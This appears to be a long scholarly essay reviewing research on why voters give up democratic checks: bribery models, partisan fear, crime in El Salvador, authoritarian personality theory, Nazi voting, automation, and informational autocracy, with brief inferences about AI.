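Without checks, the president taxes as much as he can and keeps money for himself until he values another dollar for the poor as much as another dollar of his own. The rich cannot profitably bribe him, because he already has the division he likes best and they would have to pay him more than they gained. With checks, the legislator would take any money the president set aside for himself, so the president sets aside none and the poor get all the revenue. Because he then has no money from office, even a small bribe is worth a lot to him.

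Suppose the revenue is 100, and the president values m units for himself at 12√m and each unit that reaches the poor at 1. Without checks, he keeps 36 and the poor get 64. If the rich then wanted him to divert 10 units from the poor to themselves, they would have to pay him 10.7. With checks, the same favour would cost them 0.7. They would keep paying him to divert more until they had paid him 36 in total and taken 72 from the poor.

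| | The poor get | The president gets | The rich gain, after paying the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Checks, and the rich fail to organize | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks, and the rich organize | 28 | 36 | 36 |

With checks, the poor therefore expect 100 − 72q. This is less than the 64 they get without checks when q is above 1/2, so they vote against checks if they think bribery is more likely than not. The general condition is q > R*v′(R*)/v(R*), where v′ is the slope of v. If the president cares enough about money, a bribe buys everything the poor would have received, and the condition becomes q > R*/(total revenue). For example, if his own money is worth 16√m to him instead of 12√m, he keeps 64 without checks, and the poor give up checks only if q is above 0.64.

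The poor always keep the checks if bribery is impossible and always remove them if it is certain. The rich can lose by becoming too good at lobbying. In the example, their expected gain rises to 18 as q approaches 1/2, then drops to zero because the voters abolish the checks. An honest court that catches bribery with probability s reduces the danger from q to (1 − s)q. If q is 0.8, a court that catches 40 percent of bribery lowers the danger to 0.48, and the voters keep the checks. When presidents are greedy, voters are more likely to remove checks if there is more to tax, as in countries rich in oil. In a version with a different utility function, greater inequality has the same effect. But if the leader cares only about money and not at all about the poor, they never want to free him from checks.

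Acemoglu and colleagues find a similar history, which they call the "politics of betrayal", in all three countries. Ecuadorians elected Abdalá Bucaram in 1996 on a promise of redistribution, but he imposed austerity. Lucio Gutiérrez won on a left-wing platform and also abandoned it. When Rafael Correa took office in 2007, he warned supporters, "We won the elections, but not power," and told Congress that his government was not for sale. The new constitution let him dissolve the legislature once per term. In Venezuela, two parties had shared power since a pact in 1958, and Carlos Andrés Pérez had brought in free-market reforms after campaigning on a different platform. Hugo Chávez promised to end a democracy that served only "oligarchical sectors". In 2004 his allies enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32. Bolivia's Evo Morales lacked the two-thirds majority needed to control the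 constitutional assembly and had to settle for a limit of two terms. Even so, the share of Bolivians satisfied with their democracy rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 50 percent in 2009.

The model explains why voters would give up checks, which anger at corruption alone does not, since angry voters might be expected to want more checks. The case studies are weaker support. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that they cannot pin down the mechanism and that none of the three presidents said checks make politicians cheap to buy. Voters may have wanted an outsider, or a share of the oil money. Peru also fits the model badly. Alberto Fujimori closed Congress in 1992, and voters later approved a constitution that strengthened his office, but he was a market reformer who offered little redistribution from the rich.

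### Protection from the other party

The second threat is that the other party will attack democracy first. Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, argue that this fear leads people who value democracy to support attacks on it. They call this the subversion dilemma, after the "security dilemma" in international relations. In a security dilemma, as Pentland and Tsai (2024) explain in *Toward building deliberative digital media*, one country arms itself out of fear, its neighbour sees the weapons as a threat and arms too, and eventually one of them attacks, although both would have preferred peace.

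In an essay with the same title as the study, the researchers compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, but their argument fits a different game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by betraying the other whatever the other does, so reassurance would be useless. Suppose instead that a party's supporters get 3 if both parties keep to the rules, 2 if only their own party breaks them, 1 if both do, and 0 if only the other party does. If p is the chance that the other party will break the rules, keeping to them is worth 3(1 − p) and breaking them is worth 2(1 − p) + p. Keeping to the rules is better when p is below 1/2. As in Weingast's game, the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other.

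American partisans expect the other side to be far more willing to break democratic rules than that side says it is. Braley and colleagues asked 1,973 partisans about seven undemocratic actions, such as banning the other side's rallies or reducing its polling stations. According to MIT News' *Facing up to democratic distrust*, Democrats thought Republicans would be willing to take 5.0 of the seven, while Republicans said they would take 1.2. Republicans thought Democrats would take 5.2, while Democrats said 1.5. People who expected more rule-breaking from the other side were more willing to break the rules themselves, even after the researchers accounted for how much they disliked that side and how extreme their own policy views were. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* (Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) found similar misperceptions in two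 studies of 2,200 Americans.

A correlation could mean that people who want to break the rules invent a fear to justify it. To test this, Braley and colleagues asked 2,543 people what the other side would do, and after each question told a randomly chosen group what that side's supporters had actually said. On a scale from 0 to 1, the control group rated their opponents' willingness to subvert democracy at 0.64, compared with 0.40 among those who saw the answers. Those who saw the answers were also less willing to break the rules themselves and less likely to vote for candidates who did. A second experiment, in which the 1,848 participants were less able to guess what was coming, gave broadly similar results.

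A German team repeated the experiment in a country with many parties, where it is harder to say who the "other side" is. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, found that the correction lowered people's own willingness to subvert democracy from 0.25 to 0.19. This drop of 0.4 standard deviations is large for a few minutes of survey feedback. It is also 8 percent larger than the original effect, which implies that the original was about 0.37.

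*Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) compared this correction with 24 other treatments in a study of 32,059 Americans. Only six of the 25 reduced support for undemocratic practices. Correcting beliefs about the other side's commitment to democracy worked best, lowering support by 5.8 points from an average of 26.5 on a 100-point scale. Telling people that their own party would dominate politics for the foreseeable future was among the least effective. This fits the theory rather well, since it helped to reassure people that the other side would play fair but not that it would lose.

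Votes may be harder to change than attitudes. In the same study, the control group scored 52.5 on support for undemocratic candidates from their own party, twice their score on support for undemocratic practices. Treatments that made people dislike the other party less also tended to reduce support for such candidates, so dislike and fear probably both affect how people vote. Voelkel and colleagues were comparing strategies and did not expect a single online session to have large and lasting effects.

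The reassuring answers may also not be fully accurate. Partisans are describing themselves, and in candidate-choice experiments people excuse violations by their own side that they condemn in principle. The answers also come from ordinary voters, whereas the people who would subvert an election are politicians. Voelkel and colleagues note that nearly 300 candidates who had denied or questioned the 2020 result won Republican nominations in 2022. A Democrat who learns that most Republican voters like democracy still has reason to worry about those candidates.

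In the experiments by Bor and Mazepus, accusations meant to spread this fear had little or no effect, though if fear matters this much, a leader should be able to win support by spreading it. The two sets of results are compatible if most partisans are already so afraid that one more accusation adds little, while they learn something new from a credible correction. Years of accusations could still have created the fear, but neither study tested that.

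### Protection from danger

In El Salvador the enemy was criminal gangs, which extorted shopkeepers and bus drivers and controlled who could enter whole neighbourhoods. In 2015 the country had more than 100 homicides per 100,000 people, one of the highest rates in the world. Nayib Bukele became president in 2019. In May 2021 his party's new majority in the legislature dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the constitutional chamber, which had earlier ruled against his detention of people who broke COVID-19 quarantine. The replacement judges soon ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term, despite a constitutional ban.

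In March 2022 gangs killed 87 people in three days. The legislature declared a state of exception, which suspended the right to a lawyer on arrest, let the police hold people for 15 days without bringing them before a judge, and let the authorities intercept communications without a warrant. The legislature was still renewing it every month in 2025. By then the police had arrested more than 85,000 people, well over 1 percent of the population. Bukele said in late 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. Human rights groups have counted hundreds of deaths in custody.

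The government reported 114 homicides in 2024, a rate of 1.9 per 100,000. Critics point out that the official figures leave out people killed by the police and many bodies found in unmarked graves. They also say that the rate had already fallen by about half before Bukele took office, and that his government secretly negotiated with the gangs, which the US Treasury also alleged in 2021. Bukele denies the negotiations. The undercount probably makes the decline look somewhat larger than it was, but a fall this large is hard to dismiss. People could also notice it without official statistics, because they could suddenly visit relatives across town.

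Bukele won re-election in February 2024 with about 85 percent of the valid votes, and most polls in 2025 put his approval above 80 percent. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to abolish presidential term limits and lengthen the term from five years to six. Around the same time, a poll by the Central American University in San Salvador found that nearly six in ten people thought criticizing the president or the government was likely to have bad consequences for the critic. Some poll respondents therefore probably said they approved of him out of caution. The 2024 result suggests that much of the approval was real, since people voted in secret, though the election took place under emergency rule and the opposition parties were weak.

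El Salvador cannot show how much liberty people would give up for how much safety, because Bukele offered Salvadorans only one combination of the two. *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Marcella Alsan and colleagues, 2023) studied this tradeoff during the COVID-19 pandemic, with about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. It used both natural differences in how much people worried about their health and experiments that changed how much they worried. An increase in worry of one standard deviation raised willingness to sacrifice civil liberties by 68 to 83 percent of the gap between the average American respondent and the average Chinese respondent, who was more willing.

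People with less money or education, and members of disadvantaged racial groups, were less willing to give up rights than better-off people in the same country. People who had lived under communism were also less willing. These groups probably expected the authorities to use the new powers on them. This complicates the first argument, in which the poor want to free the leader from checks. The difference may be that the poor in the model expect money from an unchecked president, whereas during the pandemic they could expect fines and police stops. In El Salvador, poor neighbourhoods experienced the arrests but also gained most of the new safety.

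### Can voters take the powers back?

The main objection to all three arguments is that giving up checks in self-defence may be irreversible. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues omits this problem because it ends after one presidency. In the worked example with q at 0.8, the poor expect 42.4 with checks and 64 without. If an unchecked president became impossible to remove and kept everything from the second term on, the poor would gain from abolishing checks only if they gave each term at most about a third of the weight of the one before, and few people are that impatient.

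The change that makes the president too expensive for the rich to bribe may also make him indifferent to the people who elected him. If he truly cares about the poor, he will go on giving them 64. But Acemoglu and colleagues say that his concern for his group partly represents concern about his own career, and he has less reason to care once he no longer needs votes.

Voters can sometimes recover the checks they gave away, but it tends to take years and a split among the powerful. Venezuelans could not vote out Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. The electoral authorities declared him the winner in 2024, although tally sheets collected by the opposition showed that he had lost heavily. Ecuadorians restored presidential term limits by referendum in 2018, but they got the chance only because Correa's chosen successor had turned against him. Bolivians voted in 2016 against letting Morales run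 again, but the constitutional court allowed it anyway. He resigned in 2019 after a disputed election, mass protests and pressure from the army, and voters removed his party from power in 2025.

A better reply is that keeping the checks can also have irreversible consequences. Someone who expects the other party to rig the next election, or a gang to kill their son, cannot safely wait. The strength of this reply depends on how justified the fear is. Salvadorans were right about the gangs, but American partisans seem to be badly wrong about each other's voters. In an emergency, people may also stop wanting the special powers before the leader is ready to return them. Alsan and colleagues found that willingness to sacrifice rights declined over the first months of the pandemic and then levelled off.

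### If the threat comes from AI

These studies did not cover AI, so the predictions here are inferences. If people come to see the owners of AI companies as a rich elite that can buy legislators and regulators, many would probably support a president who promises to control the companies without interference from Congress or the courts. That support would probably be weaker if courts and regulators were honest and visibly resisted the companies' lobbying. Giving up checks on the president would also be riskier than in the model, because a company that runs systems he depends on could pressure him without bribing him. People who fear that a rival party or country will use AI to entrench itself are likely to want their own side to take control first. Credible evidence of restraint would probably reduce both fears, and Pentland and Tsai suggest providing it through outside observers and costly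 signals of good faith. That will be difficult if the other side's most important systems are secret.

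## The view that upheaval makes people want strong authority

The voters in Svolik's model, like those of Acemoglu and colleagues, know what they want and work out how to get it. An older tradition in sociology and psychology starts with people who are disoriented because war, an economic slump or rapid change has destroyed the order they relied on. On this view, many of them want a strong authority to restore that order, and some want this more than any particular policy.

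### From Fromm to Altemeyer

Erich Fromm, a psychoanalyst who had fled Nazi Germany, argued in *Escape from Freedom* (1941) that freedom can be a burden. Medieval Europeans had little choice about their work or beliefs, but church, guild and village gave them a secure place. The Reformation and capitalism gradually removed these ties. People became free from the old authorities without gaining the confidence to do much with their freedom, and many felt alone and insignificant. Fromm thought people could escape these feelings by submitting to someone stronger, often while dominating someone weaker, by trying to destroy what frightened them, or by copying everyone else until they had no separate self left to feel anxious. He thought Nazism offered the first escape to Germany's lower middle class, which had lost its savings in the inflation of 1923 and much of its standing when the monarchy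 fell.

Fromm's book offers an interpretation of history more than a testable theory. Most people in modern societies live with the burden of freedom without looking for a dictator, and the book gives little help in predicting who will look for one, or when.

Hannah Arendt, another refugee, made a more testable claim in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). She argued that totalitarian movements recruit isolated individuals whom no class, party, union or local body represents any longer. In Germany, war, inflation and unemployment had broken up the old classes and left many people in this position. She thought Stalin deliberately produced the same isolation in the Soviet Union. Lonely people lose the everyday contact that helps them check what is real, so they more readily accept an ideology that explains everything from a single premise. If Arendt is right, these movements should grow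 fastest where social ties are weakest.

Theodor Adorno and three psychologists, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford, looked for the cause in individual character. For *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), they questioned about 2,000 Americans, mostly white, middle-class Californians. Their F-scale (F for fascism) measured how far people agreed with statements on topics such as children's obedience, respect for authority and the punishment of sex crimes. It was meant to detect people who might support fascism without asking them about it. They based it on a Freudian theory that children of harsh parents repress their anger, learn to idealize authority, and later turn the anger on weaker groups.

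The F-scale had serious faults. Agreement with any of its statements counted as authoritarian, and some people agree with almost anything. Less educated people do this more often, which made them look more authoritarian than they were. The interviewers who asked people about their childhoods already knew their scores, so they could easily find the harsh parents they expected. Critics such as the sociologist Edward Shils added that the scale missed authoritarians on the left.

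Bob Altemeyer, a Canadian psychologist, rebuilt the scale in the 1970s and 1980s. Adorno and his colleagues had listed nine traits, but Altemeyer found only three that reliably went together: submission to established authorities, aggression towards people those authorities condemn, and attachment to convention. He worded half of his statements so that agreeing with them lowered a person's score, which meant that a habit of agreeing no longer raised it. He also dropped the Freudian explanation, arguing instead that people learn these attitudes from parents, friends and experience, mostly in adolescence. By "right-wing authoritarianism" he meant deference to whatever authorities were established, so the term could describe a loyal Soviet communist.

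Altemeyer's scale has a different problem. Many of its statements concern religion, sexuality and dissent, so it partly measures the intolerance that researchers use it to explain. *Social Equality Is Rather Threatening Than Normative to Authoritarians* (Hadarics, 2025) contrasts Altemeyer's view of authoritarianism as a cluster of learned attitudes with a later approach that treats it as a predisposition towards order and sameness. The political psychologist Karen Stenner is the best-known advocate of this later approach.

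### Stenner's interaction

Stenner measures the predisposition by asking people whether, for example, obedience matters more in a child than self-reliance, or good manners more than curiosity. The questions don't mention politicians or minorities, so the answers are less likely to simply reflect people's political opinions.

In *The Authoritarian Dynamic*, Stenner (2005) argued that this predisposition does little by itself. It produces intolerance when people perceive a "normative threat", meaning that the values they share with others are breaking down or that the leaders who hold the group together are failing. *Authoritarianism in America*, an essay that applies her theory to right-wing populism, puts it in one line:

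intolerance of difference = authoritarian predisposition × normative threat

Taken literally, this would mean that nobody is intolerant in calm times. A looser version, of the kind researchers can estimate from survey data, adds separate terms for the predisposition (P) and the threat (N), both on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, it might be

intolerance = 0.3 + 0.1P − 0.1N + 0.4PN

| | Weakest predisposition (P = 0) | Strongest predisposition (P = 1) | Gap |
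|---|---|---|---|
| No threat (N = 0) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Full threat (N = 1) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The two kinds of people differ little in intolerance in calm times, but the gap between them grows fivefold under threat. If people are spread evenly between the extremes, average intolerance rises only from 0.35 to 0.45, so a pollster who tracked only the average would miss most of the change. The theory also explains how a country can seem to turn authoritarian within a few years even though its people's characters have barely changed.

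Stenner tested this by randomly assigning Americans to read different invented news reports. Some were reassuring, while others described a public that no longer agreed on anything or leaders who did not deserve trust. The threatening reports made people with a strong authoritarian predisposition less tolerant. People with a weak one, whom Stenner calls libertarians, tended to become more tolerant, perhaps because the reports reminded them what they valued.

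Physical danger seems to affect different people than normative threat does. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, a study of the 2017 British election campaign, during which terrorists attacked Manchester and London, found that libertarians became more conservative when they felt threatened by terrorism, whereas normative threat widened the gap between authoritarians and libertarians. *The authoritarian dynamic and Brexit* (Stevens and Banducci, 2022) found a similar division over leaving the European Union, with worry about immigration's economic and cultural effects mattering more to libertarians and lost faith in established authorities mattering more to authoritarians. A crisis that both frightens people and discredits their leaders could therefore move both groups.

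Stenner worries that democracy, with its constant public disagreement, provokes authoritarians. Dunn tested this in *Authoritarianism and Intolerance Under Autocratic and Democratic Regimes*, using data on more than 75,000 people in 75 countries. The authoritarian predisposition was more strongly linked to intolerance in democracies, but authoritarians there were still more tolerant than authoritarians in autocracies. Dunn grants that Stenner may be right about young democracies that become more diverse within a single generation.

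Stenner also measures mainly intolerance, rather than acceptance of an unchecked ruler. Intolerance could plausibly lead to that acceptance, since a leader who silences dissenters supplies the unity that authoritarians want. But someone can want stricter morals and harsher sentences and still expect the president to obey the courts.

### Who voted for the Nazis?

Weimar Germany is the case Fromm and Arendt most wanted to explain. Under 3 percent of eligible voters voted for the Nazi Party in December 1924, and 31.1 percent did in July 1932. The ballot was secret and no opinion polls survive, so researchers have to infer who voted for the party from local election results and the census.

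*Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) did this for 681 precincts covering almost the whole country. Arithmetic alone limits how many people in a group could have voted Nazi. If a precinct has 1,000 eligible voters, of whom 400 are self-employed, and 700 people vote Nazi, then at least 100 of the Nazi voters must be self-employed, because only 600 eligible voters are not. King and colleagues combined these limits with a statistical model that compared precincts with similar religious makeup and unemployment.

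They found that people hurt by the slump voted in different ways. Unemployed people were less likely than average to vote Nazi and turned to the Communists and, in Protestant areas, also to the Social Democrats. The Nazis' most disproportionate support came from people who had lost income but were unlikely to lose their work: shopkeepers, artisans, small farmers, domestic employees and relatives who helped in a family business. Blue-collar and white-collar workers in Protestant areas voted Nazi at about the national rate.

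King and colleagues explain this by ordinary self-interest. The Communists promised to help the unemployed but threatened private property, which struggling shopkeepers still had. The Nazis defended property and promised cheap credit and relief for farmers. On this reading, voters punished the governing parties, as voters do in most slumps, and chose the radical party that suited their circumstances. This would explain the vote without assuming that people wanted to escape freedom or had authoritarian personalities.

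The estimates are rough because King and colleagues had to estimate 30 unknown numbers from 11 known ones in each precinct. They estimated that more than 90 percent of the self-employed in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi, which is hard to believe of any large group. They also could not explain why self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment seemed to favour the Social Democrats and the Catholic Centre Party.

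Religion also mattered a great deal. King and colleagues estimate that 44 percent of Protestants voted Nazi, compared with 16 percent of Catholics. They point to material reasons, such as welfare programmes linked to the Catholic Church and a Nazi inheritance policy that did not suit farmers in the south and west. But the Church also told its members not to vote Nazi and gave them a close-knit community, which is the kind of protection Arendt would expect. She also gets some support from the estimate that, in Protestant areas, about half the people who had stayed at home or voted for a minor party in 1930 moved to the Nazis by July 1932. Some of them may have been the unattached people she described. Others were supporters of small parties that had collapsed.

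Between 1930 and 1932, Chancellor Heinrich Brüning made things worse by using emergency decrees to cut spending and raise taxes. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) compared 98 cities and about 1,000 districts over the four elections from 1930 to 1933. In most of the analyses, a one standard deviation increase in austerity went with a Nazi vote share between a quarter and half a standard deviation higher. The analyses used changes within each place over time, which removes the effect of permanent local differences such as religion.

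A collapsing economy might have both led a city to cut its budget and radicalized its voters. To separate the effect of the cuts from that of the economy, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues used the share of each city's 1929 spending that came from federal transfers. Cities that had relied more on these transfers lost more when Berlin cut them, and the 1929 share did not depend on how the local economy fared afterwards. The effect was slightly larger when measured this way. They also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders and again found more Nazi votes where taxes had risen more.

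Cuts to health and housing had the clearest effects. Death rates rose where health spending fell most, and when Galofré-Vilà and colleagues accounted for deaths, the link between health cuts and the Nazi vote shrank by about a third. Unemployment alone was a less reliable predictor, which fits the findings of King and colleagues.

Failing banks had a similar effect. Doerr (2020) studied 205 municipalities and found that incomes fell by 6 to 8 points more than average where firms depended on Danatbank, which collapsed in 1931. Exposure to the bank added as much as 2.5 points to the Nazis' gains between September 1930 and July 1932. A Jewish banker, Jakob Goldschmidt, had run Danatbank, and Nazi propaganda used this. The effect on votes was larger in cities with a history of antisemitism.

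These studies provide little evidence on whether Nazi supporters were isolated. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) tested that more directly by comparing the number of clubs in 229 towns in the 1920s with records of who joined the Nazi Party. The clubs included choirs and groups for gymnasts, chess players, pigeon breeders and veterans. The party grew faster where there were more clubs per person. An increase of one standard deviation in clubs per person was associated with at least 15 percent faster entry, and between 1925 and January 1933 the rate of joining was 27 percent higher in towns with an above-average number of clubs than in other towns. The pattern held both for clubs that mixed different kinds of people and for exclusive ones. Members carried the party's message to people who already knew and trusted them.

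Some other trait may have led certain towns to have both more clubs and more Nazi recruits. To address this, Satyanath and colleagues used the number of clubs in the 1860s, when many local associations still existed because of the democratic revolution of 1848. Towns that had more clubs at that time also had more Nazi recruits in the 1920s and 1930s, even though the founders of those clubs had wanted parliaments and civil rights.

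This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Arendt's thesis, but it does not refute everything she wrote. The study compares towns, so it cannot rule out that the loneliest people in a sociable town were the first to join. Party members were a small minority, and the link with votes was weaker, with denser clubs associated with a gain of only about 1.4 points in 1930 and 1933. Arendt was also thinking of the loss of class and party loyalties, which a chess club might not replace. Still, defenders of the isolation thesis now have to explain why an active social life helped the Nazis recruit.

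The effect of clubs on Nazi recruitment also depended on how stable the state government was. Clubs and recruitment were strongly linked in German states with unstable governments. The link was weak in Prussia, where the same coalition governed for most of the period, and absent in other states with stable governments. This fits Stenner's theory fairly well, because people who watched their leaders fail had more reason to doubt them, although nobody measured authoritarian predispositions at the time. Another possible explanation is that stable governments were better at policing the Nazis. Prussia's interior ministry banned Nazi uniforms and rallies and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking.

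None of this explains the dictatorship by itself. In March 1933, when Hitler was already chancellor and controlled the radio, the Nazis still won only 44 percent of the vote. He needed the votes of other parties in parliament to gain the power to rule without it.

### Robots and the radical right

Automation offers a more recent test, because it threatens livelihoods without a war or a general slump. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) covers voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job is a poor measure of how much they stood to lose from automation, because a machinist who lost his job to a robot and now delivers parcels would look safe.

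Anelli and colleagues instead estimated which jobs a person of a given age, sex and education would probably have held in that region before robots spread. They scored each job by how easily machines can do it, averaged the scores according to how likely the person was to hold each job, and multiplied the average by the pace at which the country adopted robots. Suppose a man would have had an even chance of being a welder, with a score of 0.8, or a caretaker, with a score of 0.2, so his average is 0.5. If his country adds two robots per thousand workers, his exposure is 0.5 × 2 = 1. A graduate in the same town with an average of 0.1 has an exposure of 0.2.

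People with higher exposure were more likely to support radical-right parties. An earlier working paper by Anelli and his co-authors used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the part of each country's adoption that did not depend on its own politics or economy. It found that exposure also made people less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. Those results matter here because people can vote for the radical right without wanting unchecked power. Some of these parties respect the courts, and some of their voters only want less immigration.

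The electoral effect can be small and still decide an election. In *Political machinery*, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not grown in the years before. But Donald Trump won each of these states by less than one percentage point, so almost anything that helped him a little could have decided the result.

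There is less evidence on AI itself, and it concerns what people want governments to do about lost jobs, not how those who lose them vote. An article in Social Europe (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 24,493 people in 11 rich countries. Respondents wanted the strictest regulation of AI that replaces workers when the job losses brought firms no extra profit, somewhat less strict regulation when profits rose, and the least strict when new jobs were also created. Left-wing respondents generally wanted stricter rules, but the effect on jobs changed radical-right voters' answers about as much as anyone else's.

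Majorities in all 11 countries also wanted an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from around 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in Britain. An independent regulator is a check on power, so this is some evidence against the idea that worry about AI leads directly to support for a strong leader. However, most of these people were considering a hypothetical loss and might feel differently after a real one.

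### Money or culture?

Many political scientists think that the radical right's voters are reacting mainly to immigration, changing values or their own group's loss of status. In *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding?* (Grossmann 2020), Larry Bartels describes a survey of Republicans he ran in January 2020. About half agreed that the traditional American way of life was disappearing so fast that they might have to use force to save it, and a similar share agreed that strong leaders sometimes have to bend the rules. The best predictor of agreement with such statements was what Bartels calls ethnic antagonism, which includes the belief that immigrants and Black Americans get more than their fair share from government. It predicted these views better than economic conservatism or enthusiasm for Trump did.

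Comparing predictors in this way cannot settle the matter. Suppose a man loses his job to a robot, comes to blame immigrants and then votes for the radical right. His opinion of immigrants will predict his vote better than his exposure to robots does, because it is the more immediate cause, even though losing his job led him to that opinion. Anelli and colleagues nevertheless found an effect of robots after controlling for hostility to immigrants, fear of lost status and traditional values. They also found that the effects of automation and these attitudes on the vote depended on each other.

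The better evidence for an economic cause comes from shocks that local culture is unlikely to have caused, such as the failure of a distant bank or a cut in federal transfers. Voters in the affected places moved towards the extremes, so hardship itself affects how people vote and isn't just a pretext for prejudice. The best evidence for a separate cultural cause comes from Stenner's experiments, in which reading a page of news about moral disagreement changed people's attitudes while their incomes stayed the same.

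Culture and organizations also seem to determine how people act on economic anger. The United States had very high unemployment in the 1930s too, without a comparable turn to extremist parties. Stanig told PsyPost that he suspects the decline of trade unions is part of why anger about automation has helped the right. A later study by Anelli and others, covering 15 western European countries from 2002 to 2018, found that union membership fell in regions with more exposure to robots, mainly because workers moved into industries where unions were weak. Robots may therefore both create a grievance and weaken the unions that used to turn such grievances into demands for higher wages. This restores a little support for Arendt's argument, since whom people's ties connect them to may matter more than how many ties they have.

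### If AI displaces many workers quickly

No country has yet been through this, but the view implies that demand for a strong leader would rise most where jobs vanish quickly, governments cut support at the same time and politicians clearly don't know what to do. If the Weimar pattern holds, the keenest supporters may be people who keep working for much less money, such as freelancers and owners of small firms, while those who lose their jobs turn to the left. People with a strong authoritarian predisposition might even welcome AI policing and surveillance if a leader they trusted promised to restore order with it. But displaced voters could also turn against the AI companies. Social Europe's article cites Republican opposition to data centres in Texas and calls by Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, for restrictions on AI as early signs of a split between the populist right and the technology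 industry. That anger could lead to regulation and compensation if there are strong unions or credible opposition parties, but otherwise it could help a president who promises to punish the companies and then keeps their systems for his own use.

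## The view that rulers manufacture consent or silence

A shopkeeper ruined by a bank failure knows that something has gone wrong, but whether he blames the president, the bankers or a foreign enemy depends largely on what he reads and hears. A ruler who controls that information can win approval he has not earned. He can also do without approval if he makes it too dangerous for people to say what they think. If the repression ends, he is likely to keep the loyalty of people who believe in him but may lose that of people who were only pretending.

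### Dictators who want to be liked

Many twentieth-century dictators ruled openly by fear. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, argue that a growing number of their successors rule by seeming competent. Their data cover leaders who came to power after 1945 and lasted at least five years in a non-democracy. The share who presided over more than ten political killings a year fell from 62 percent of leaders who started in the 1980s to 28 percent of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent of those who started in the 1970s to 16 percent of those who started in the 2000s.

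The newer rulers also talk differently. Guriev and Treisman counted words in the speeches of 18 leaders. Words about violence made up 1.41 percent of the total for open dictators such as Stalin and Franco, 0.51 percent for newer rulers such as Vladimir Putin and Hugo Chávez, and 0.65 percent for democrats such as Barack Obama. The newer rulers also talked about the economy more than twice as much as the open dictators did. But the sample included only five newer rulers, and Guriev and Treisman picked them partly because they had killed and jailed few people.

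Alberto Fujimori of Peru was such a ruler. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage. When an aide suggested sending death threats to a television magnate, Montesinos refused, because he thought the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet had got into trouble that way. Instead, he had the man stripped of his Peruvian citizenship, and the man lost control of his station under the rules against foreign ownership of the media.

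*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) models the logic as a game. The ruler is either competent or incompetent. An informed elite can tell which, but the public has to guess from its living standards, state propaganda and anything the elite manages to say in independent media. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him. He can spend money on propaganda, on censorship, on buying the elite's silence or on police to put down a revolt. This spending lowers living standards, so if he spends too much on hiding his failures, the public is more likely to notice them.

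A simplified example shows how people can reason well and still be wrong. Suppose that half of all rulers are competent, and that the economy has a bad year 20 percent of the time under a competent ruler and 60 percent of the time under an incompetent one. The elite warns the public about every incompetent ruler unless he silences it, which he manages with probability c. If people live through a bad year and hear no warning, the chance that their ruler is competent is

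0.2/(0.2 + 0.6c)

If c is 0.9 and people know it, they put this chance at 27 percent and revolt. If they wrongly believe c is only 0.2, they put the chance at 62.5 percent, keep the ruler and blame the bad year on luck. The ruler therefore needs people both to miss the news and to underestimate the censorship.

According to Guriev and Treisman, this is why the newer rulers rarely burn books or put a censor in every newsroom. In Singapore, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew won over the shareholders of the main media companies, whose boards then restrained the journalists. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán withheld state advertising from critical radio stations until they were weak enough for his allies to buy. Guriev and Treisman also cite Margaret Roberts's research on China, which found that blocking a website outright prompts people to look for a way around the block, but making it slow or hard to find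 does not.

The method gets harder as the elite grows. If a ruler has a 90 percent chance of silencing any one critic, he has a 59 percent chance of silencing all five in a group of five, but less than a 1 percent chance of silencing all fifty in a group of fifty. Guriev and Treisman therefore expect informational autocracy mainly in moderately developed countries. In poorer countries, plain repression is often cheaper. In the richest, too many people are well informed for the method to work. In between, the outcome depends on how easily the state can dominate the media. *How Modern Dictators Survive*, an earlier version of Guriev and Treisman's theory, implies that an incompetent ruler's reputation can improve while living standards fall, as long as the economic shocks are not too large.

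If the theory is right, educated people should be more aware of censorship than other citizens and think less of the ruler. Guriev and Treisman tested this with Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017, which surveyed about 1,000 people a year in each of more than 120 countries. They compared people who had completed higher education with others in the same country and year. In countries with a free press, both groups gave similar answers about media freedom. The gap widened as censorship increased, and in censored countries the less educated were up to 8 percentage points more likely to say that the media were free. Educated people also approved less of their leaders in authoritarian countries, but more in well-established democracies. Even in the autocracies, they were more satisfied with their lives than others, so general pessimism does not explain their lower approval.

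These gaps fit the theory, but they could have other causes. Educated people may dislike autocrats because they want political rights, however competent the ruler is. Less educated people may be more afraid of the pollster. A gap of 8 points is also too small for deception of the less educated alone to explain approval ratings of 70 or 80 percent.

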